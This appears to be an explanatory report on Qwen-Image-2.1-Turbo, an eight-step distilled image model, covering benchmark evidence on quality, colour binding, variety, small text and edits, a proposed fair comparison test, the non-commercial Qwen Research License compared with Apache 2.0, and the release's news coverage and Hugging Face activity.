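The sample images on Qwen's model card show Turbo at its best but not how often it fails, because a developer can generate many pictures and publish only the good ones. Suppose one model gets a difficult poster right in 80% of attempts and another in 20%. The weaker model still has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one good poster in ten attempts. The two models' published samples would look much alike, even though a user who generated a single poster would be four times as likely to get a good one from the stronger model.

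### Qwen-Image-Bench and the base model

Alibaba has made stronger claims for the base model. Martindale reported that its developers said Qwen-Image-2.1 beat Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on internal benchmarks. Researchers have also used Alibaba's public benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench, to compare several few-step models with their originals.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Professional artists helped write them, drawing on 17 kinds of work. The benchmark scores each picture on up to 56 detailed points and combines the scores into five categories: quality, aesthetics, match with the prompt, fidelity to the real world and creative generation.

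An AI model called Q-Judger does the scoring. The researchers built it on Qwen3.6-27B, one of Alibaba's language models, and trained it on ratings by 80 annotators from art academies. At least three annotators rated each training picture without knowing which model had made it. Q-Judger's ranking of image models had a rank correlation of 0.92 with that of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

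Alibaba therefore wrote the test, trained the judge and entered its own models. The results don't look crudely biased, since Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came only fifth of 18 models. A subtler bias is possible, because Li and colleagues also recommend the benchmark as a signal for improving image models. If Qwen trained a model to score well with Q-Judger, its score would partly reflect training for the test.

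Li and colleagues published their results in May 2026, four months before Qwen-Image-2.1 came out. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a later paper by Tencent's WeChat Vision team, gives Qwen-Image-3.0 a score of 61.7 but doesn't include Qwen-Image-2.1. Even a reliable score for the base model would be weak evidence of Turbo's quality, because distillation changed the weights. The benchmark also has no editing tasks, so it doesn't measure one of Turbo's two main uses.

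Readers also can't compare the base model's score from one laboratory with Turbo's score from another. Nvidia measured 49.1 for the original Qwen-Image, while *WeLM-Image* gives 46.3. This gap is larger than most of the differences between few-step models and their originals. Scores on GenEval, a test of simple scenes, can vary even more. Baidu lists Z-Image-Turbo at 0.823, but *WeLM-Image* lists it at 0.748. Different settings or model versions may explain these gaps.

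### Colours on the wrong objects

Comparing a fast model with its original is more reliable when both scores come from the same laboratory. Four such pairs of scores are available for GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Its "attribute binding" category tests whether each colour goes with the right object, using prompts such as "a red cup and a blue book".

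The table shows the slower model's score first and the faster model's second. The ERNIE-Image and Z-Image scores come from Baidu, and the others from *WeLM-Image*. The fast versions of ERNIE-Image, Z-Image and WeLM-Image all use eight steps. Boogu-Image-0.1 is another open model with a Turbo version.

| Model | Attribute binding | Colours | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Image | 0.793 → 0.730 | 0.928 → 0.920 | 0.855 → 0.798 | 0.886 → 0.867 |
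| Z-Image | 0.770 → 0.680 | 0.930 → 0.890 | 0.620 → 0.650 | 0.840 → 0.823 |
| WeLM-Image | 0.743 → 0.690 | 0.907 → 0.867 | 0.748 → 0.800 | 0.851 → 0.836 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1 | 0.638 → 0.518 | 0.840 → 0.742 | 0.825 → 0.888 | 0.812 → 0.779 |

The overall scores fall by only 0.015 to 0.033, partly because all these models almost always succeed at the easiest task, drawing a single object. Scores for attribute binding fall much further, by 0.053 to 0.120.

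GenEval normally uses 400 pictures for this category, four for each of 100 prompts. On that basis, ERNIE-Image got 317 right and its Turbo version 292. Chance alone could produce a score difference of about 0.06 between two equally good models, so this drop would be weak evidence by itself. The score fell in all four pairs, which is more convincing.

The position scores show no such pattern. Baidu's eight-step version of ERNIE-Image was worse than the original at placing objects, but the other three fast models were better than their originals. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The ERNIE-Image result alone is not enough evidence that eight-step models have weaker layouts.

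A likely reason for the mixed-up colours is that a few-step model has fewer chances to revise its early predictions. At high noise levels, the network's prediction blends many possible scenes, some with the cup on the left and others with it on the right. As the scene becomes definite, the network has to move the red to wherever the cup ends up. With a schedule shift of 3, half of the steps happen before the noise level falls to 0.75, so the base model would have 20 passes to match colours with objects, compared with four for Turbo.

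Running the model for more than eight steps may not help much. In WaveSpeed's *Z-Image-Base vs Z-Image-Turbo*, an informal test on a vendor's blog, increasing Z-Image-Turbo's steps from 8 to 12 reduced small glitches along edges but barely changed the composition.

Turbo may lose less quality than these models did. Z-Image and WeLM-Image use 50 steps with classifier-free guidance, which takes two forward passes per step, so distillation had to cut 100 passes to 8. If Qwen-Image-2.1 runs without guidance, Turbo only cuts 40 passes to 8, a factor of 5. But Turbo also has to learn editing, which Z-Image-Turbo doesn't do.

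### Better-looking pictures from fewer steps

A fast model can still score higher than its original on some measures. WeLM-Image's eight-step version was worse at attribute binding than the 50-step model, but it scored higher on Qwen-Image-Bench, with 56.0 against 54.2. Boogu's Turbo version scored lower than its original on the same benchmark, with 51.3 against 52.6.

Z-Image's and Boogu's developers both rated their own Turbo models higher than their non-Turbo ones. Z-Image's model card on Hugging Face lists visual quality as "High" for the 50-step model and "Very High" for the eight-step Turbo. Boogu's Turbo version got four stars for realistic photographs and the base version three, according to *Boogu Image 0.1 Turbo fp8*, the page for a compressed copy.

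The training that accompanies the reduction in steps can explain such gains, though the reduction itself can't. A table of training stages in *Z Image Turbo*, another copy of the Z-Image card, lists reinforcement learning for Z-Image-Turbo but not for the 50-step Z-Image. Baidu also used reinforcement learning on ERNIE-Image-Turbo, which it says has "higher aesthetics" than the original. The 50-step models might have improved as much or more with the same training.

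This complicates any comparison between Turbo and its base model. If Turbo's portraits turn out to be more attractive, that won't prove that eight steps are enough to match 40, because Qwen may have given Turbo training that the base model lacks. The reason for the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the missing steps contributed, though hardly to a user choosing which model to download.

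### Less variety between seeds

A user who runs the same prompt with several seeds usually wants different pictures to choose from. OneIG-Bench's diversity score is higher when pictures made from the same prompt differ more. The scores below are for English prompts and come from the same two sources as before.

| Model | Slower version | Faster version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Image | 0.169 | 0.123 | −27% |
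| ERNIE-Image, with rewritten prompts | 0.241 | 0.221 | −8% |
| Z-Image | 0.194 | 0.139 | −28% |
| Boogu-Image-0.1 | 0.207 | 0.143 | −31% |
| WeLM-Image | 0.192 | 0.209 | +9% |

The scores of three of the four fast models fell by more than a quarter with the original prompts. Z-Image's fell by 45% with Chinese prompts. Diversity is one of five equally weighted parts of the OneIG-Bench score, and it accounts for about 60% of Z-Image's overall decline in English.

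Distribution matching distillation (DMD) can cause this loss of variety because it only lightly penalises a model for leaving out some kinds of pictures, and built-in guidance can add to the loss. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range further. If a reward model consistently rates close-up portraits slightly higher than full-length ones, training will favour close-ups even when both fit the prompt.

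Some variety may be lost before distillation begins. The Z-Image team rates the diversity of its earliest model, Z-Image-Omni-Base, as high. It rates Z-Image, which was trained further on selected examples, as medium, and Z-Image-Turbo as low. The first two models both take 50 steps, so the number of steps can't explain the drop from high to medium.

WeLM-Image is the exception, possibly because of its training method. Tencent's team combined DMD-style training with MeanFlow, a method in which the student learns the average velocity over a whole step instead of the velocity at its start. In the one-number example, the many-step path from a starting noise of 0.5 ends at +1. The velocity at the start is 0.5, so a single step using it ends at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the useless average. The average velocity over the path is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a single step using that ends at 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

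To find these averages, the software runs the teacher in many small steps across each of the student's eight intervals. The student then learns to cover each interval in one step. A student that follows its teacher's paths should be able to produce most of the images its teacher can, which would preserve variety. One model isn't enough to establish this, and WeLM-Image's eight-step version did get worse in another respect. Its OneIG-Bench score for matching a requested style fell from 0.365 to 0.312. Qwen hasn't disclosed how it trained Turbo, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Turbo has lost variety.

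Rewriting prompts can make up for some of the lost variety. Baidu's "prompt enhancer" expands a short request into a detailed description. With it on, ERNIE-Image-Turbo had a diversity score of 0.221, higher than the 50-step model's 0.169 without it. The enhancer probably adds different details on different runs, so the prompt varies as well as the noise. Users of Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo could do the same by hand, by specifying a different pose, setting or camera angle each time. But the enhancer also lowered ERNIE-Image-Turbo's attribute-binding score from 0.730 to 0.703.

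### Small text

In tests, using fewer steps did little harm to how well models rendered long passages of text. On LongText-Bench, averaged over English and Chinese, ERNIE-Image scored 0.964 with both 50 steps and eight. With fewer steps, WeLM-Image went from 0.931 to 0.933, Boogu from 0.961 to 0.958 and Z-Image from 0.936 to 0.922.

Length and size are different problems, though, since a long passage can be in large letters and a product label may have only a few tiny words. Boogu's makers gave their base model four stars for both simple and dense text, but gave Turbo four for simple text and three for dense. The four-step model that Qwen made from Qwen-Image-2.0 also had trouble with tiny text.

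The last denoising step is a likely source of errors in fine strokes, because no later step can correct them. With a schedule shift of 3, the base model's last step would start from a latent with about 7% noise, when most strokes are already in place. Turbo's last step would start at 30% noise, so it would have to distinguish faint parts of characters from noise in a single pass.

The VAE also limits how small text can be and stay legible, whatever the number of steps. It compresses each side of the image 16-fold, so a letter 24 pixels high is one and a half latent positions tall. Users can check the limit by passing a real poster through the VAE alone. If the small print comes out illegible, neither Turbo nor the base model can draw it reliably at that size.

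### Fidelity in edits

Edits could lose less quality than pictures made from text alone, because fewer pictures fit the request. When an edit changes only the colour of a teapot, for example, the original photo almost completely determines the rest of the picture. The path from noise to image is then almost straight, so long steps should do little harm.

The network still has to copy the details accurately, and people notice small errors in faces and lettering. Larger edits also bring back the uncertainty. If the user asks for a person in a photo to turn around, the model has to generate the back of the jacket in eight steps, because the photo doesn't show it.

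The available test results are discouraging, but they come from a case rather different from Turbo's. *TurboFill* (2025) tested three inpainting models, which fill in a masked part of a picture. It reduced them from 50 steps to four with a LoRA, a small add-on that adjusts a model's weights, and all three became significantly worse. The LoRA came from a general text-to-image model, so it hadn't been trained to fill gaps. Turbo uses twice as many steps, and Qwen presents it as a model for both generation and editing. If Qwen distilled it on both tasks, it should avoid much of this loss.

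### Harder fine-tuning

Many people download an image model to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures so that it learns a character, product or style. The Z-Image card lists fine-tuning as "Easy" for the 50-step model and "N/A" for Z-Image-Turbo.

Ordinary training can undo the distillation. In the earlier one-number example, where the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, suppose the student has learned to turn positive noise into +1 and negative noise into −1 in a single step. Flow matching pairs each noise value with a random clean value, so the student's guess is exactly right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, which gives an average squared error of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A guess of 0 is always wrong by 1, so its average squared error is only 1.

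Flow matching therefore pushes the student back toward the average. In a real model, brief fine-tuning may do little harm, but long fine-tuning can bring back the blur that distillation removed. The model might then need more steps or another round of distillation.

People still adapt eight-step models. Baidu's page for ERNIE-Image-Turbo lists 14 adapters and 11 fine-tuned versions, although these counts don't show how well any of them work at eight steps. Because the base model's weights are also public, users of Qwen-Image-2.1 can instead train a LoRA on the base model and load it into Turbo. It will load, since the two networks have the same structure, but it may work less well because it was trained on slightly different weights.

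### A fair test

Anyone with a suitable graphics card could compare the two models directly. The base model should run at 40 steps and Turbo at eight, both at 2048 × 2048 pixels, in the same software and number format, and with guidance and automatic prompt rewriting off. Comparing their images would show how much quality Turbo still lacks. Running the base model at eight steps too, and comparing those images with Turbo's, would show how much the retraining achieved.

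Home AI Bench compares models in a similar way, using the same prompts and seeds for every model and running each at its recommended settings. In October 2026 it tested an eight-step LoRA for MOSS-Image, an open model with a 5-billion-parameter generator. The same method would suit a test of Turbo.

The tester should write the prompts before seeing any results and keep every picture, including the failures. Each likely cost needs its own measure.

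| Possible cost | What to generate | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up attributes | Two or three objects with different colours | Share of pictures with every colour on the right object |
| Less variety | Eight seeds for each prompt | Average difference between the 28 possible pairs |
| Errors in small text | The same sentence at several sizes | Wrong, missing or extra characters as a share of the total |
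| Less faithful edits | Changes to one marked area | Difference from the original outside that area |

LPIPS, the image-difference score that Unsloth used for its compressed files, would work for testing both variety and edits. Broken pictures also differ from one another, so the variety test should count only pictures that fit the prompt. In the edit test, the VAE changes the picture slightly even without denoising, and the tester should measure that change separately because it isn't due to Turbo.

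Judging general quality requires people, who should see the two pictures side by side in random order without knowing which model made which. The margin of error for the winner's share is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of independent comparisons. With 100 comparisons, it is about ten percentage points, so a result of 54 to 46 would not show that either model is better. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 600 comparisons. Li and colleagues have released their prompts and Q-Judger, which would make a larger test practical. Any bias towards Alibaba's style would matter less here because both models come from Alibaba.

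The tester could also give both models the same amount of time. If Turbo is about five times as fast, it can make five pictures while the base model makes one. Suppose the base model succeeds in 80% of attempts and Turbo in 60%. If Turbo's failures are independent, the chance that at least one of its five pictures is good is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But a model with little variety tends to repeat its mistakes. If Turbo always succeeds on 60% of prompts and always fails on the others, five attempts are no better than one.

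## How was the release received, and what does its licence allow?

The licence allows research and evaluation, so anyone may download Turbo and compare it with the base model. Using it to make pictures for a shop requires a separate agreement with Alibaba. Qwen's first image model had no such restriction, and critics objected to the change when the base model came out in September 2026. Turbo followed three weeks later with the same licence label, and drew short news items but little independent comment.

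### What the Qwen Research License allows

The label "qwen-research" refers to the Qwen Research License Agreement. Cornelißen (2026) quoted the base model's version in *Modell-News*, an article on the German site KIberblick. Section 2 of that version lets people use, copy, share and modify the "Materials" (the model and its documentation) "FOR NON-COMMERCIAL PURPOSES ONLY". For any commercial purpose, they have to email Hangzhou Tongyi Laboratory, an Alibaba AI lab, to ask for a separate licence.

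"Non-commercial" may have a narrower meaning in this licence than in everyday speech. In a 2023 research licence for its Tongyi Qianwen models, the forerunners of today's Qwen models, Alibaba Cloud defined the term as "for research or evaluation purposes only". If the current licence keeps that definition, it excludes even some uses that make no money, such as a parent making a birthday card with Turbo. Alibaba is unlikely to object to that, but a charity planning a poster campaign would have good reason to ask first.

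Businesses can still use the model for evaluation. A food company could test whether Turbo keeps the lettering on its packaging intact, but would need a commercial licence before putting the resulting pictures in its catalogue. The clause that Cornelißen quoted has no exemption for small firms.

The table compares these terms with Apache 2.0, the licence of the first Qwen-Image.

| Use | Qwen Research License | Apache 2.0 |
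|---|---|---|
| Measuring the model's quality for a research paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing it in a company before deciding whether to adopt it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sharing a compressed copy for research | Allowed, with conditions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Making a birthday card at home | Unclear | Allowed |
| Making product pictures for an online shop | Needs a commercial licence | Allowed |
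| Running the model for paying customers | Needs a commercial licence | Allowed |

### Copies, adapted models and pictures

Several other clauses appear in jklj077's *Update LICENSE* (2024), an edit to the licence file of the small language model Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen may have changed them since, so a company should check the file that comes with Turbo.

The 2024 licence lets users pass on copies and modified versions if they include the agreement, mark the files they changed and keep Qwen's copyright notice. abenzerps' compressed copies of Turbo and Unsloth's copies of the base model are still labelled "qwen-research", so downloading a compressed copy does not avoid the restriction on commercial use.

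People own the modifications they make, as long as they comply with the agreement. If an illustrator trains a LoRA to make Turbo imitate her drawings, she owns the LoRA and can share it with researchers. Using it for paid commissions would still be a commercial use of Turbo, so she would need a licence for that.

The licence probably doesn't give Alibaba ownership of the pictures. Alibaba Cloud's 2023 definition of "Materials" covers the model and its documentation, and "any output therefrom" appears separately in the 2024 text. This makes little difference to a business, because generating a picture to sell is a commercial use of the model. It is less clear what happens if a researcher makes a picture for an experiment and sells it years later. The 2024 licence also requires anyone who trains another AI model on the output and distributes that model to credit Qwen in its documentation.

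Under another clause of the 2024 text, a user who sues Qwen or anyone else, claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's rights, loses all licences under the agreement on the day the case begins. A photographer who found that the model reproduced one of her pictures could still sue, but she would have to stop using the model. Apache 2.0 has a narrower version, in which suing over patents ends only the user's patent licence.

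Neither licence guarantees that the pictures are free of other people's copyrighted material. Chinese law governs the 2024 agreement, and the courts in Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction, even over disputes with foreign companies. Apache 2.0 doesn't specify a governing law or a court.

### The earlier models under Apache 2.0

VentureBeat's *Qwen-Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator* reported that the first model was released under Apache 2.0. This licence lets anyone, including companies and hosting providers, use the model commercially, modify it and redistribute it free of charge, provided that they give attribution and include the licence text.

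Cornelißen found that four earlier models were available under Apache 2.0: the first Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-Edit, Qwen-Image-Layered (which separates a picture into layers) and Qwen-Image-2512, an update from December 2025. Qwen cannot withdraw the licence's copyright permission from people who comply with its terms. Cornelißen expected these models to remain the practical choice for many users, although he considered them weaker than version 2.1.

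The first Qwen-Image also needs more memory than Turbo, because it is much larger. A business that wants to run it in fewer steps could add Qwen-Image-Lightning, after checking the add-on's own licence.

The change also affects companies that sell access to image models. They can offer the first Qwen-Image without asking Alibaba, but they would need its permission to offer Turbo to paying customers.

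### "Open weights" or "open source"?

In news coverage of the September release, TechNode called the base model "open-source", while Martindale called it "open-weight". "Open-weight" is accurate for both the base model and Turbo, since anyone can download their parameters.

Many developers use "open source" in a stricter sense. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the best-known definition, rejects licences that forbid use in a particular field, such as business, so a licence limited to non-commercial use does not qualify. Apache 2.0 meets the definition. The OSAI Index (2025), which records how open AI models are, lists it as an approved licence in its entry for QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen language model.

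People also disagree about whether a suitable licence is enough to make a model open. Source code lets a programmer see how a program works and rebuild it, but a model's weights don't reveal how its developers trained it. The OSAI Index therefore covers documentation too, and lists QwQ-32B as having neither a datasheet (a description of the training data) nor a peer-reviewed paper. By that stricter standard, even the first Qwen-Image was not fully open, because Qwen released the weights but not the training images.

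Some people loosely call any model they can download "open source". A hobbyist may never notice the difference, but a company that sees the phrase in a headline might build a product around Turbo and only later discover the licence's restriction.

### The objections in September

Cornelißen considered Qwen-Image-2.1 a technical advance because it combined generation and editing, which Qwen had previously handled with separate models. But he described it as a strong image model that people aren't allowed to deploy, and he thought the licence was more newsworthy than the benchmark scores. A team that had relied on Qwen-Image as its free option could not simply upgrade.

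Cornelißen compared the release with two other Chinese releases from the same few days, both language models. StepFun had announced Step 5 Preview and promised its weights for October, but had not yet published a licence. China Telecom's Xing4.0 had received the least attention of the three, but he thought it had the most practical value for his readers because it came with an Apache 2.0 licence. Xing4.0 can't replace Qwen-Image-2.1 because it doesn't make images, but it shows that some Chinese developers were still releasing models for unrestricted commercial use that month.

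The French article *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, on the programming site Developpez.com, also reported that some observers had noticed the model was no longer under the Apache 2.0 licence. It is hard to tell from these two articles how many users objected.

Version 2.1 was released on more restrictive terms than the first Qwen-Image. But Qwen-Image-2.0 had launched without weights, so version 2.1 gave researchers a model they could run and examine themselves. Qwen had already applied the same research licence to Qwen2.5-3B on 18 September 2024, although most other sizes in that family came with Apache 2.0 (Qwen, 2024).

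Alibaba does not appear to have answered the objections or explained the change. Its decisions about language models suggest a commercial motive. In August 2026, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that the company planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue from its next open-weight model.

eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* described how this could work. Developers can build on the free 27-billion-parameter model and later move to the much larger Max model. If they pass a $50 million revenue threshold, they have to negotiate with Alibaba or pay for its API. In November, Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that the company had kept the weights of its next flagship private.

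Qwen-Image-2.1 and Turbo don't follow the same pattern. They are much smaller than the free language model but have stricter terms. This may be because a business can easily run a 7-billion-parameter image model on its own graphics card, and would have less reason to pay for the API if it could do so commercially for free. That is speculation, and Alibaba may have had other reasons, such as the rights to its training images.

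### Commercial use through the API

Developers who don't want to negotiate a licence for the weights can use Alibaba's hosted API. 钛媒体 reported that the platform was promoting it for design, online retail and content creation, which are mostly commercial. API customers don't receive the weights, so what they may do depends on the platform's service terms instead of the research licence.

However, API customers have to send their prompts and reference photos to Alibaba's servers. A manufacturer with pictures of an unreleased product might prefer to negotiate a licence and run Turbo on its own computers. API customers also can't fine-tune the weights themselves or keep using an old version after Alibaba withdraws it.

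The licence matters especially for Turbo because many uses that need speed are commercial. gen-ai.news suggested that Turbo would suit interactive editors, where a person waits for each change before asking for the next. A company could build a prototype of such an editor under the research licence, but would have to use the API or get a commercial licence before selling the editor.

### News coverage of Turbo

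The coverage of Turbo consisted mainly of announcements. In English, gen-ai.news welcomed the lower computing cost, but it didn't test the model.

Three Chinese news items appeared at 16:15 on 11 October. 钛媒体 and the business news outlet Jiemian used almost identical wording, so both probably worked from the platform's announcement. The third item, DoNews' *千问上线Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro与Turbo API* (2026), said that the service made edits of people and products much more consistent but cited no test, and a closing note disclosed that an AI model had written the item automatically. The three items are therefore good evidence of what Alibaba announced, but not of what independent users thought.

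The base model had received more varied coverage. Martindale's article in Tom's Hardware presented it as competitive with image models from OpenAI and Meta, and the article's summary described its pictures as "high-quality". Cornelißen and the French article brought up the licence. Turbo was not out yet, so the praise is not a review of it, but the objection to the licence also applies to Turbo because Qwen gave it the same licence label.

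There appear to be no detailed independent hands-on reviews of Turbo and no substantial forum discussion, so it isn't clear whether users generally like it.

### Activity on Hugging Face

Qwen's official Turbo page had 496 likes and five community threads in a copy stored on 11 October, two days after the release. The table also includes two pages for compressed copies, one of Turbo and one of the base model.

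| Page | Date of the count | Likes | Community threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's official Turbo page | 11 October | 496 | 5 |
| abenzerps' compressed Turbo | 5 November | about 5,660 | 50 |
| Unsloth's compressed base model | 22 September | 19 | 1 |

abenzerps' page had more than eleven times as many likes as the official one, but it had 25 more days to collect them. Smaller files also appeal to people with ordinary graphics cards. The counts can't show whether the compressed copy was really more popular, because that would require figures for both pages on the same day. Nor can they show that interest in Turbo exceeded interest in the base model, since Unsloth's count comes from only two days after that model's release.

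Anyone with a Hugging Face account can like the model without downloading it, and some people use likes as bookmarks, so the number of likes isn't a count of users. It also leaves out API customers and people who got the files elsewhere. Even a download count would include failed installations and automated downloads, and it wouldn't measure the quality of the pictures.

The thread counts are just as hard to interpret, because Hugging Face's community section contains questions, bug reports and proposed file changes as well as opinions. Fifty threads could mean that many people are enthusiastic about a model or that many can't get it to work.

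### Software support

Diffusers supports Turbo most directly, through its pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.1. Qwen's page also has links for opening the model in the online coding services Google Colab and Kaggle, and in the image-making apps Draw Things and DiffusionBee, which run on Apple devices.

Hugging Face adds these links automatically based on a model's format and labels, so they don't show that anyone has tested Turbo in each app. The page for abenzerps' compressed copy, for example, links to LM Studio, a program mainly for running chatbots, probably because LM Studio opens the same types of file.

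ComfyUI lets people build an image-making process by connecting blocks on the screen. Unsloth lists ComfyUI among the programs that can run its compressed version of the base model, and abenzerps labels the compressed Turbo files for ComfyUI too. Turbo's unchanged architecture should make it fairly easy to support. Users who get poor pictures still need to check that ComfyUI is applying Turbo's own eight-step schedule before they blame the model.
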